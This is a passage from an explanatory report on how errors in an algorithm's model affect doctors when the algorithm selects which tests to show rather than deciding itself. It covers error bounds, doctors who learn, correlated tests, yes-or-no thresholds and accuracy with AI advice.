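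Critics at the time objected that correlation doesn't account for how serious particular mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, such as the best applicants for a fixed number of places, which requires a good ranking. That seems right for admissions but is less convincing for the severity of a disease. A doctor may treat a patient differently at a severity of 2 than at 8, so a wrong score can affect treatment even if the patients are ranked correctly.

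The choice of measure also changes which tests the doctor should see. If she sees tests 2 and 3, the best pair by squared error, her predictions have a correlation of 0.59 with the outcome. If she sees all three, the correlation is 0.94, because test 1 has most of the information and her exaggeration of it barely changes how she ranks patients. A hospital that only wanted to know which patients to see first should therefore show her test 1, even though hiding it reduces squared error.

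Crude formulas still require their developers to choose relevant variables and get the signs right. Equal weights are mainly an advantage when data are scarce. According to Dawes, fitted weights do better once there are more than 15 or 20 past cases per variable. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) also cautions that this research does not establish that linear formulas generally do better in new settings.

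### Deciding algorithms that only answer yes or no

So far, the deciding algorithm has predicted a number, and every error in its weights has changed that prediction. Many real systems only choose between two actions, and some errors in their weights don't change which action they choose.

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) studies a clinician who chooses between watching a patient and treating aggressively. The paper sets welfare at 1 for a healthy patient who avoids treatment and 0 for a sick patient who goes untreated. Treatment cures the disease but has side effects, so every treated patient has the same welfare U, between 0 and 1. Treatment is the better choice if the probability of disease is above 1 − U.

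Suppose U is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.2, and the patient's true risk is 0.3. Any estimate above 0.2 leads to treatment, and it makes no difference whether the model puts the risk at 0.25 or 0.95. An estimate of 0.19 leads to watching, which costs 0.1, the distance between the true risk and the threshold. In general, as Dominitz and Manski show,

loss = |threshold − true probability| if the estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold, and 0 otherwise

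An American guideline advises doctors to consider preventive drugs for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. If a woman's real risk is 3%, software that predicts 30% would lead to the same advice as software that predicts 3%.

This loss rises in a single step, like the loss from selection, even though no human is involved. Part of the protection that selection provides therefore comes from the fact that each test can only be included or left out. The rest comes from the doctor weighing the results herself.

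An error in a selecting algorithm's weights changes the tests for all of a doctor's patients or for none. A yes-or-no algorithm decides separately for each patient, so the same error usually changes the treatment of a few patients near the threshold, and the total harm depends on how many there are. In this case, the margin condition of Audibert and Tsybakov applies to patients instead of tests.

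A developer can also correct some errors of a yes-or-no algorithm by changing its threshold instead of its model. If the software reports half of every patient's true risk, halving the threshold restores all the right decisions. In calculations with four groups of patients, Dominitz and Manski found that choosing thresholds to suit a wrong model often brought its worst-case loss close to zero when they assumed that risk never falls from one group to the next. Without that assumption, the losses remained large, even with unlimited data.

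## What if the algorithm is wrong about the person it helps?

The calculations so far assumed that the selecting algorithm's model had the doctor's weights, h, exactly right and was wrong only about the true weights, a. Unlike a deciding algorithm, a selecting algorithm needs h, because the value of a test, 2aᵢhᵢ − hᵢ², depends on how the doctor reads the result. Errors in h can therefore also lead it to choose the wrong tests. It also needs more data, because records of test results and diseases are enough to estimate a, but estimating h requires records of what doctors concluded from the results they saw.

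Developers could skip this step and assume that the doctor reads every test correctly. Noti and colleagues call such an algorithm naïve. It sets h′ᵢ equal to a′ᵢ, so its estimated value for each test is a′ᵢ², which is never negative. With no budget limit, it orders every test. In the three-test example, the doctor then sees all three results, and her error is 0.2525 instead of 0.0925, even though the algorithm has every true weight exactly right.

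The naïve algorithm is sometimes harmless. With no budget limit, ordering every test is correct whenever they all have a positive value. In the example, every test except test 1 has a positive value.

### Errors about the doctor's weights

Suppose the algorithm has the true weights right, but its estimate of the doctor's weight for each test may be off by up to ε. It computes

estimated value of test i = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − h′ᵢ)²

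This can be too low by at most 2ε|hᵢ − aᵢ| + ε², or too high by at most 2ε|hᵢ − aᵢ| − ε², as long as ε is no larger than |hᵢ − aᵢ|. When the algorithm swaps one test for another, it has underestimated the dropped test relative to the added one, and the two ε² terms cancel. The general bound on selection loss then becomes Corollary 6.6, for two sets with the same number of tests:

selection loss ≤ 2ε × the sum of |hᵢ − aᵢ| over the tests on which the two sets differ

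The bound for errors about the true weights had |hᵢ| where this one has |hᵢ − aᵢ|. They differ because a test is worth most to a doctor who gives it the correct weight, and its value changes little if her weight is slightly off. Misjudging a doctor's weight therefore matters less when that weight is nearly right than when it is far off.

Noti and colleagues remark that errors about the world can worsen decisions substantially more than errors about the doctor when she has the direction of a test right, and that the reverse holds when she has it wrong. For test 1, the factor is 0.8 for errors about the world and 0.5 for errors about the doctor. If the true weight were 0.3 and hers −0.2, the factors would be 0.2 and 0.5. The first claim fails when she has the direction right but gives the test less than half its true weight. With a true weight of 0.5 and a doctor's weight of 0.1, the factors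 are 0.1 and 0.4, so the error about the doctor has the larger bound.

For the three-test example with no budget, the table shows how wrong the algorithm has to be about the doctor before it makes a wrong choice.

| Test | Right choice | The choice changes when | Size of error needed | Jump in the doctor's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hide | h′₁ falls below 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | show | h′₂ reaches 0.4 or 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
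| 3 | show | h′₃ reaches 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |

To cause the same wrong choices, the algorithm's errors about the doctor's weights must be exactly twice as large as its errors about the true weights, which were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.025. This is because a test stops being useful when the doctor's weight reaches double the true one. The jumps are the same as before.

A larger error in the algorithm's model of the doctor can also do less harm than a smaller one. If the algorithm estimates her weight for test 1 at 0.5, it shows her the test and her error rises sharply. If it estimates the weight at −0.1, which would mean she reads the test backwards, it correctly hides the test, even though she doesn't read it backwards.

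Corollary 6.6 doesn't cover test 2, because it requires the algorithm's error about the doctor to be smaller than the doctor's error about the test. The doctor reads test 2 perfectly, so |h₂ − a₂| is zero and the formula would give a loss of zero, but the real loss is 0.04, or ε². Noti and colleagues think the algorithm's error is more plausibly the smaller one. That seems less plausible for experienced doctors, whose errors about their tests may be smaller than any program's errors about the doctors.

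It also seems doubtful when one program serves many doctors. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, different groups of practitioners read the same urine culture very differently, so a program with a single estimate for everyone would be wrong about many of them.

Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, give some idea of how well a program can learn about people it wasn't trained on. They trained one on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made about criminal defendants. For each new prediction, it predicted whether an existing risk algorithm would be more accurate than the person's own first guess. It was right 74.1% of the time with new people and new defendants, compared with 62.5% for always trusting the person. The program had learned something useful but was still wrong in about a quarter of cases. Some of those errors were probably about the defendants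 rather than the people.

### A doctor who learns

A doctor who misreads a test may improve with practice. In the learning model of Noti and colleagues, hᵢ is the weight she starts with. After she has seen test i a total of m times,

(aᵢ − her current weight)² = φ(m) × (aᵢ − hᵢ)²

The function φ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as m grows, more quickly for a faster learner. She learns about each test separately, and only by seeing it, so her weight for a test that the algorithm never orders stays wrong.

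The algorithm now picks tests for one patient after another. It aims to minimise a weighted sum of the doctor's errors, where the weights are 1 for the first patient, δ for the second, δ² for the third and so on, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. When δ is close to 1, future patients count almost as much as the present one. The factor δ can also stand for the chance that the doctor and the algorithm will still be working together at the next patient.

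This creates a trade-off between helping the doctor now and letting her learn. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm shows her all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. If it shows her only tests 2 and 3, her error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because she never learns test 1. If all patients count equally, showing all three tests gives a lower total error from the third patient on.

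One might expect the best plan to start with easy tests and move on to harder ones. Noti and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal plan that orders the same tests for every patient. The value of a test is then the total reduction in error from always showing it:

value of test i = aᵢ²/(1 − δ) − D × (aᵢ − hᵢ)², where D = φ(0) + δφ(1) + δ²φ(2) + …

D measures how long the doctor's initial mistake persists. It is 1 if she learns after a single use and close to 1/(1 − δ) if she hardly learns. For the fast learner, test 1 is worth showing when δ is above 0.64. At δ = 0.9, its value is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, the highest of the three.

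The naïve algorithm chose badly for the doctor with fixed beliefs, but it makes the best possible choice for this one. Noti and colleagues show that when δ is close enough to 1, the best set is the most informative one the budget allows. An algorithm that has the true weights can find that set without knowing anything about the doctor.

### Three kinds of error

Noti and colleagues give a separate bound for each quantity that the algorithm could get wrong, assuming it gets the others right. The first two bounds again compare sets of the same size.

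Corollary 6.8 covers errors of up to ε in the doctor's starting weights:

selection loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − δ) × the sum of |hᵢ − aᵢ| over the tests on which the two sets differ

This is the earlier bound summed over all patients. The same calculation gives a tighter bound, with D in place of 1/(1 − δ), because her starting weights matter only while she is still learning. For the fast learner with δ = 0.9, the tighter bound is ten times smaller. In the example, the algorithm would now wrongly hide test 1 only if it estimated her starting weight for that test at about 1.25 or more, instead of the true 0.8.

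Corollary 6.10 covers errors of up to ε in the true weights, provided ε is no larger than |aᵢ| or |aᵢ − hᵢ|:

selection loss ≤ 2ε × the sum of |aᵢ/(1 − δ) − D(aᵢ − hᵢ)| over the tests on which the two sets differ

An error in a′ᵢ now changes both how informative the test appears to the algorithm and how far from the truth the doctor appears to be. If she underrates a test and the algorithm overestimates its true weight, the test looks more informative than it is, but she also looks further off than she is, so the two effects partly cancel. If she overrates a test and the algorithm underestimates its true weight, the test looks less informative than it is and she again looks further off, so both effects count against showing the test.

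Test 1 is of the second kind. With δ = 0.9 and a fast learner, the expression between the bars is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. If her starting weight were −0.2 instead of 0.8, it would be just as far from the true weight, but below it instead of above it, and the expression would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

Corollary 6.12 covers errors about how fast she learns. If the algorithm's estimate of D is off by at most ε,

selection loss ≤ ε × the sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests on which the two sets differ

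A wrong estimate of the doctor's learning speed hardly matters for tests she already reads well, since she has little left to learn. It matters a lot for test 1, and the size of the added error depends on the direction of the mistake. With δ = 0.9, an algorithm that treats a fast learner as someone who never learns hides test 1, which adds 0.65 to her total error. An algorithm that treats someone who never learns as a fast learner keeps showing her test 1 while she goes on misreading it, which adds 1.6.

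### A test that the doctor never sees

When the doctor's beliefs were fixed, underestimating the weight of test 1 did no harm because the algorithm was right to hide it. When the doctor learns, this becomes the harmful mistake. The numbers below follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper itself.

Take the fast learner and δ = 0.9 again, and suppose that the algorithm is wrong only about the true weight of test 1. Its estimated value for the test is

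10(a′₁)² − (a′₁ − 0.8)²

This is positive when a′₁ is above about 0.19. If the estimate is 0.2, the algorithm shows her all three tests, she learns them with the first patient, and her total discounted error is 0.2525. If the estimate is 0.19, she never sees test 1. Her error is then 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later patient, which totals 0.0925 + 9 × 0.09 = 0.9025.

A deciding algorithm with the same estimate of 0.19 would do far better. Its error of 0.11 on one weight would cause a loss of 0.0121 per patient, or 0.121 in total. So a selecting algorithm can turn a modest error into a large and permanent one by depriving the doctor of the practice that would have corrected her.

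The doctor's ability to learn can also make selecting information better than deciding for her. If the algorithm overestimates all three weights by the same amount, it shows her every test, and she makes no errors after the first patient. An algorithm that decides would repeat its mistakes with every patient. The doctor does as well as the deciding algorithm once the overestimate reaches about 0.09, compared with 0.29 when she couldn't learn. If the algorithm instead underestimates all three weights, the underestimate must reach about 0.21 before she does as well, which is almost the same as without learning.

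Noti and colleagues reply that their bounds for the learning case overstate the harm, since a real algorithm would probably improve its estimates too. They leave that case to future work. Their reply is weakest for hidden tests, because the algorithm in their model receives only the results of the tests it orders. If it never orders test 1, it has no results with which to correct its estimate. It might detect that outcomes vary more than tests 2 and 3 can explain, and could work out the cause if there were only one hidden test and no noise, but not if there were ten hidden tests or if outcomes also depended on chance. Developers would need data from elsewhere, or would have to order hidden tests occasionally to learn about them.

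The model also assumes that the doctor learns, but it doesn't specify what feedback she gets or how she uses it. A single patient's outcome can't reveal three separate weights, so the doctor who learns everything at once is an unrealistic limiting case.

### Do people learn from repeated help?

Noti and Chen looked for learning in the same study. They asked 1,096 online workers to each estimate how likely 50 defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants first estimated each defendant's risk alone. Depending on their group, they then saw the risk algorithm's estimate every time, never, at random times, when the trained program judged that it would help, or only when it was more accurate than their own. The last group shows the best that such a program could do, because choosing when to show the estimate required knowing what each defendant later did.

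If people learned, their first estimates should have improved. Noti and Chen counted how often these were at least as accurate as the algorithm's.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
|---|---|
| never | 52.5% |
| at random times | 56.8% |
| always | 58.0% |
| only when it was more accurate | 60.6% |
| when the program judged it would help | 62.5% |

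Only the last two groups in the table improved significantly between the first and second halves of the session. The gains were weaker when measured against what the defendants actually did. Participants never found out the real outcomes, so the algorithm's estimates were their only feedback, and some of what they learned was to copy those estimates. The algorithm never estimated a defendant's risk as zero. People without its help did so in 10.5% of cases, and those estimates were more accurate than their average. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped using zero, but people who saw it only when the program classified it as useful still used zero in 11.0% of cases.

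The theory assumes that the doctor's weights move towards the true ones. If she learned by copying the algorithm's predictions, her weights would move towards a′ instead. Her error on each test she sees would approach (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)², the error the algorithm would make if it decided, and limiting the algorithm to selection would protect much less against errors in its model. An algorithm that only selects tests gives her no predictions to copy, but to learn she then has to find out what was really wrong with her patients.

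In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to build a program that chooses its help so that people learn more. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for fictional people. For each question, the program could offer no help, an explanation alone, an explanation with a recommendation, or help on request. One version was designed to help participants answer the current question correctly, and another to help them answer later questions correctly on their own. Both took into account participants' past answers and how much they enjoyed mental effort.

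In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, the version built for accuracy consistently improved accuracy. The version built for learning produced significantly more learning than the other version only in the first experiment, and only among people who enjoyed mental effort less. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this may be because learning gives a weak signal to train on and because none of the available kinds of help reliably produced it. This suggests that φ would be hard to estimate for real people.

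Help can also reduce later performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that had the answers to a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, participants who had used the chatbot solved 57% of those three problems, while those who had worked alone solved 74%. But the rules for excluding weak participants probably removed more of them from the group without the chatbot, which would exaggerate the gap. A second experiment, with 585 people, tested participants beforehand to avoid this problem, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

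The drop was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect other differences between the groups. Those who asked for hints did no better than people who worked alone.

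*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a selecting algorithm. The 124 participants solved puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order by following five rules. In the middle part of the session, some could pay a small fee to learn the correct position of one object, chosen at random. This information was always true, and participants had to work out the rest. Unlike a test result, though, it gave them part of the answer.

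No one was offered help in the first and last parts. Between those parts, people who never had access to help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The evidence that cheap help slowed learning is weak (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test). In a further analysis, also correlational, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help gained more skill, while the number of requests was not clearly related to skill gains.

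Wu and colleagues also tried to predict each person's final performance from the middle part of the session. Their predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used the help and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. An algorithm that selects information could make the same mistake if it estimated a doctor's weights from diagnoses she made with other assistance.

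## What happens when features are correlated, decisions have thresholds or one fact is decisive?

The bounds on selection loss assume that test results are independent, the outcome is a weighted sum, only the average squared error counts, and the doctor doesn't ask why she got these tests and not others. In their closing discussion, Noti and colleagues leave relaxing these four assumptions to future work, starting with the remark that "it would be interesting to explore correlations between variables". The calculations below are therefore this report's own, except where a source is named.

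### Correlated tests

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. Some people always have a lot of it, so the sign of kidney damage is a rise above the patient's usual level. Let x₁ be today's level and x₂ last year's, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is

y = x₁ − x₂

The doctor's weights are exactly right, 1 and −1. As before, she assumes that any result she hasn't seen is average. The table compares her mean squared error with that of a doctor who uses the correlation to guess the missing level.

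| Levels shown | Doctor who assumes an average level | Doctor who guesses from the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| only one | 1.0 | 0.19 |

The first doctor does five times worse when she sees one level than when she sees none. She sees a high level today, assumes that last year's was average, and diagnoses kidney damage in people whose level has always been high. If the tests were independent, no selection could hurt a doctor whose weights were right.

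If a selecting algorithm estimates the weight of x₂ as zero, then by its estimates x₁ predicts the outcome perfectly and x₂ would only mislead the doctor, so it shows her only x₁. Her error is 1.0, the same as that of a deciding algorithm that has the same estimates and predicts x₁. The two errors would also be equal if the tests were independent, but seeing x₁ would then reduce the doctor's error from 2 to 1, whereas here her error would have been lower with no tests.

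Like the readers in Guo and Spiess's model, the second doctor knows how the features are correlated. When she sees only today's level, she guesses that last year's was 0.9 times as far from average and predicts a small rise. The algorithm still shows her only x₁, but her error is 0.19, while the deciding algorithm's remains 1.0. Much of the protection therefore depends on what the doctor assumes about results she can't see.

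### How much of the bound survives

Suppose the algorithm knows the correlation ρᵢⱼ between every two tests, knows how the doctor reads them, and always finds the set with the highest estimated value. Errors in the true weights then change the estimated value of a set A by

2 × the sum, over tests j in A, of hⱼ × (the sum of ρᵢⱼ(a′ᵢ − aᵢ) over all tests i)

The result of test j still moves the doctor's prediction by hⱼ. But whether that move helps now depends on every test correlated with j, so errors about those tests count too. The algorithm picked A over the best set A\*, so the loss can't exceed the amount by which its errors favoured A. Tests in both sets cancel, as in the original proof. If every estimate is within ε of the truth,

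selection loss ≤ 2ε × the sum, over tests j on which the sets differ, of |hⱼ| × (the sum of |ρᵢⱼ| over all tests i)

When the tests are independent, each correlates only with itself, so the inner sum is 1 and the bound is the same as the original. When ten tests all have correlations of 0.5 with each other, the inner sum is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the bound is 5.5 times looser.

In the creatinine example, if only the estimate for x₂ is wrong, the algorithm drops that test only once the estimate is off by 0.5, the same as without correlation. If both estimates are too high, an error of 0.26 in each is enough. The doctor's error then jumps from 0 to 1.0, the most the new bound allows.

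Correlation can increase a deciding algorithm's error just as much. If the algorithm overestimates ten weights by ε each, its error is 10ε² when the tests are independent and 55ε² when their correlations are 0.5, again 5.5 times as much. The doctor's loss still has an upper limit, unlike the deciding algorithm's.

### Finding the best set

The new bound assumes that the algorithm finds the best set according to its own estimates. Sorting the tests by their individual values no longer guarantees this. In the creatinine example, the two levels together are worth 0.2, but each level alone has a value of 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so an algorithm that sorted by individual value would show the doctor neither.

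Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, study how to pick the k variables that together best predict another variable, assuming whoever uses them weights them optimally. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A common shortcut, forward selection, adds at each step the variable that most improves the prediction.

Forward selection goes wrong when variables are much more useful together than separately. Das and Kempe measure this with the submodularity ratio γ, which is the sum of the gains from adding each of several variables alone, divided by the gain from adding them all at once, in the least favourable case. They prove that forward selection explains at least 1 − e^(−γ) times as much of the variation in the outcome as the best set does, which is 63% when γ is 1. Each of the two creatinine levels explains 5% of the variation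 alone and together they explain all of it, so γ is only 0.1 and the guarantee is about 10%.

Suppose an independent third test adds 0.2x₃ to the outcome and the algorithm can select only two features. Forward selection takes the third test first and then one creatinine level, which leaves an error of 0.19, whereas selecting both creatinine levels would have left an error of 0.04.

Such cases may be uncommon. Das and Kempe found that forward selection often does well on real data even when the variables are strongly correlated. Guo and Spiess found something similar in their data on Minneapolis homes. When they ranked features by how much each helped alone, the list was full of near-duplicates (floor area, bathrooms, total rooms, bedrooms), and using five features left 63% of the original error, compared with 47% for five features chosen by forward selection. They could also check every possible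 fixed set of up to three features, and forward selection had found the best one each time.

### Outcomes that are not weighted sums

Suppose there are only two blood groups, equally common, and a transfusion is risky when the donor's and recipient's groups don't match. Neither person's group predicts the risk without the other's, so a linear model gives both a weight of zero however much data it has. A selecting algorithm with that model hides both groups from a doctor who would have known to check whether they match. A deciding algorithm with the same model predicts the average risk for everyone, so the two algorithms lead to the same errors.

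The argument behind the bound doesn't need a weighted sum, though. For any true relationship, and any way of reading the results that the algorithm correctly anticipates,

selection loss ≤ 2 × the typical error of the algorithm's model × the typical difference between the doctor's predictions under the two selections

"Typical" again means the root mean square, here over patients. Errors in the model still matter only to the extent that the choice of tests changes what the doctor predicts, but that choice can change the predictions a lot, as the blood groups show.

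### A rare finding that decides the case

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a finding that raises the outcome by 3. If the doctor doesn't see it, the average squared error goes up by about 0.009, but the squared error for the patient who has it is about 9.

Test 2 in the earlier three-test example was worth 0.04 to the doctor, over four times as much. If the average is what matters, an algorithm that can show only one test should choose test 2. But when a patient's test 2 result is two standard deviations above average, hiding it from the doctor adds a squared error of only 0.16.

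Developers are also likely to get rare findings wrong. There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 past patients had this one, in which case an algorithm trained on their records would have no evidence that it matters and would never select it. The bound still holds. Because the finding so rarely varies, its weight after standardising is only about 0.095, so even an estimate of zero counts as a small error. The bound correctly guarantees a small average loss, but it doesn't limit the loss for a patient who has the finding.

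Giving large errors more weight would reverse the ranking. If we averaged the fourth powers of the errors instead of their squares, hiding only the rare finding would give an average of about 0.08, and hiding only test 2 would give about 0.005, assuming test 2's results are normally distributed.

Guo and Spiess offer a partial remedy, which is to choose the features to show separately for each case. For independent yes-or-no features that matter equally, they show that the best fixed set contains the features whose chance of being present is closest to 50%, so rare findings come last. An algorithm that chooses case by case should show the most surprising values, so a rare finding comes first when it is present. In their formulas, if each of many features is present in 10% of cases and there is room to show nearly 10% of the features, a fixed set leaves an error of 0.081 per feature and case-by-case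 selection leaves 0.009. But the algorithm must already have the values, so it can show a rare allergy from a patient's record but not the result of a test that nobody has ordered.

*DynamicDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis from video, suggests how much one decisive test can matter. It compared lists of ten tests for 71 clips. Diagnoses were correct 58.3% of the time when the list included a decisive test and 13.9% when it didn't. The diagnostician appears to have been an AI model, and some of the gap may come from differences between the cases.

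### Yes-or-no decisions

When the doctor only has to decide whether to treat, a test is useless unless it can change her decision. Whether it can may depend on which other tests she sees. Suppose severity is x₁ + x₂, where each result is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the doctor weighs both correctly. She treats if she expects severity to be above a threshold. The loss from a wrong decision is again the distance between the true severity and the threshold.

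| She treats above | Value of either test alone | Value of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With the higher threshold, a single result never persuades her to treat, so each test is worthless without the other. With the lower threshold, one positive result is enough, and the second test adds less than the first. For squared error, the values would be 1 and 2 whatever the threshold. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) builds a general theory on this dependence, in which the value of information comes from the decision someone will use it for.

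Thresholds also weaken the protection against model errors. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and the algorithm estimates both weights at 0.7 instead of 1. Under squared error, it would still order both tests, and the doctor would make no mistakes. With the threshold, its estimates imply that severity never exceeds 1.4 and nobody needs treatment, so it withholds at least one test to ensure that the doctor never treats anyone. A deciding algorithm with these estimates never treats anyone either, so the loss is 0.125 in both arrangements.

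Errors in the constant c, which had no effect on the selection before, can now change it, because the algorithm has to estimate which side of the threshold a patient is on. A bound still exists:

selection loss ≤ the algorithm's average error in predicting severity, counting only patients whom the doctor would treat under one selection and not the other

In the example, the two selections lead to different decisions for a quarter of patients. The algorithm underestimates these patients' severity by 0.6, so the bound is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

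Noti and colleagues note that when decisions have thresholds, an algorithm may try to "shift the human's prediction to cross a decision threshold", which they say raises questions about manipulation. It also raises a question about robustness, because an algorithm that has a patient's results before choosing which to show can often get the doctor to make the decision that is best according to its model. The model's errors then affect the patient much as they would if the algorithm decided, even though the doctor formally decides.

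### Tests ordered one after another

Doctors usually order a test, look at the result and then choose the next. In the model of Noti and colleagues, choosing tests one at a time has no advantage for a single patient, because one result never changes the value of another test. When features are not independent or their values are not additive, it can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) describes cases in which one feature indicates which others are worth having. If a first test shows which of ten further tests matters for a patient, two tests can replace eleven. But if the model is wrong about the first test, the patient can miss the only other test that mattered.

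In most of this research, the same agent chooses the information and makes the final decision, so there is no second person who might misread it. This is true of the survey's definition and of *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025). *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, however, aims to support clinicians step by step.

The model in *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) is closer to this question. A person gets a signal from an AI system, decides how much more information to gather at a cost, and then acts. The signal can be anything informative, so it could be a test result that an algorithm selected. The person interprets everything correctly.

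If there are only two possible states, such as sick and healthy, the signal never makes decisions worse on average, but with three states it can. In an example from Chen and colleagues, treatment helps a little in one state (30% likely), does serious harm in another (60%) and helps a lot in the third (10%). Without the signal, the doctor is unsure enough to order tests. The signal can make her confident enough to skip them, even though they would have led to better decisions. She saves the cost of testing, but the worse decisions harm her patients. They also show that, in such cases, making the signal more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them.

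*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* warns that benchmarks that present all the facts at once can hide this kind of early stopping. A selecting algorithm could also miss it if it predicts how the doctor will read a result but not what she will do next.

### A doctor who asks why

So far the doctor has used her test results without considering why the algorithm chose those tests. Suppose she notices that it never orders test 1, the most informative test in the three-test example. If she knows that the algorithm has no budget limit and exact estimates, she can infer that she is giving the test more than twice its true weight. She might then lower her weight from 0.8 to 0.4. But at 0.4 the test would be worth 0.08 to her, so the algorithm should order it, and she could no longer draw the same conclusion from its absence. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, which is why Noti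 and colleagues expect this case to become a game.

The selection can reveal more when the algorithm sees the case first. Guo and Spiess give an example that fits a medical record with two possible diagnoses, A and B. A third of patients have A, a third have B and a third have neither. The algorithm may show one entry, and the doctor estimates the chance of each diagnosis. For a doctor who takes entries at face value, the best rule is to show any diagnosis the patient has and otherwise show nothing, because seeing only that A was absent would raise her estimate for B from a third to a half. Her average loss under this rule is 0.074. A doctor who knows the rule concludes from a blank screen that the patient has neither diagnosis, and makes no errors.

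Suppose a fault makes the algorithm overlook B, so that patients with B also get a blank screen. The first doctor's loss rises to 0.26. The second doctor, who still trusts the rule, is certain that these patients are healthy, and her loss rises from 0 to 0.33. Treating the algorithm's choices as evidence helped her when the algorithm was good, but now the model's errors affect both what she sees and how she interprets it, so she does worse than the first doctor.

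Guo and Spiess's housing simulation shows the same pattern. The algorithm showed one feature per home. On artificial homes generated from the model, a simulated reader who drew conclusions from the choice of feature had a loss of 0.34, compared with 0.42 for one who took the feature at face value. On real homes, which the model described less well, the order reversed, with a loss of 0.44 for the first reader and 0.39 for the second. Guo and Spiess attribute this to errors in the model and recommend designing for readers who take features at face value. Finding the best rule for readers who draw conclusions from the selection is NP-hard even when the algorithm may show only one feature, and such a rule can do arbitrarily badly with a reader who misses what the selection implies.

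Suspicion is more natural when the person choosing the evidence has an interest in the result. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender can run extra experiments and report only some of them. The receiver can't see how many were run, so her beliefs may differ from what the reported results alone would suggest. Classic economic theory assumes that people are sceptical when information is withheld, but *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites evidence that they aren't sceptical enough. Real doctors are therefore probably somewhere between the two in the example, and a developer would have to find out where before predicting how a faulty selection would affect them.

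## What if the algorithm recommends an answer or offers a shortlist?

Besides selecting tests, an algorithm can recommend a diagnosis that the doctor may overrule, or give her a shortlist of diagnoses to choose from. It can also make the decision itself within limits that she sets. Because the algorithm then supplies answers as well as information, the harm from its mistakes depends on how many of them she stops.

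### A doctor who takes advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser. It covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. The doctor forms her own opinion, sees the AI's answer and may then switch to it. The formula uses four numbers:

- p, the doctor's accuracy alone
- q, the AI's accuracy
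- R, how often she switches when they disagree and the AI is right
- W, how often she switches when they disagree and the AI is wrong

If the two make their mistakes independently, and she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, then

accuracy with advice = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − W) + (1 − p)qR

The first term covers cases where both are right. In the second, she is right, the AI is wrong and she keeps her answer. In the third, she is wrong, the AI is right and she switches.

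Suppose the doctor is right 80% of the time on her own, and her errors are independent of the AI's. When they disagree, she switches to the AI's answer 70% of the time if it is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. Her accuracy with the AI is then the sum of three probabilities: that both are right, that she is right and keeps her answer when the AI is wrong, and that she is wrong and switches when the AI is right. If the AI's accuracy is 0.9, hers rises to 0.72 + 0.04 + 0.126 = 0.886. If the AI's accuracy is 0.6, hers falls to 0.48 + 0.16 + 0.084 = 0.724, which is worse than the 0.8 she would have achieved without it.

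With these rates, the formula simplifies to 0.4 + 0.54q. When the AI's accuracy falls by one percentage point, the doctor's falls by about half a point, whereas accuracy would fall by the full point if the AI made the decision. With advice, the doctor does better than she would alone if q is above about 0.74, and better than the AI alone if q is below about 0.87, so the combination beats both only between those values.

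Her loss is limited, as it is when an algorithm selects tests. Even if the AI were always wrong, she would still be right in 40% of cases, as long as her trust in it didn't change.

In general, advice helps if it corrects more mistakes than it causes, that is, if (1 − p)qR > p(1 − q)W. This condition is harder to meet for experts because they have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. With the same switching rates, a doctor who is right 95% of the time benefits only if the AI is right more than 93% of the time.

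She also has to be able to tell good advice from bad. If she takes both equally often (R = W), her accuracy becomes p + R(q − p). This is between her own accuracy and the AI's, so she can never do better than the more accurate of the two.

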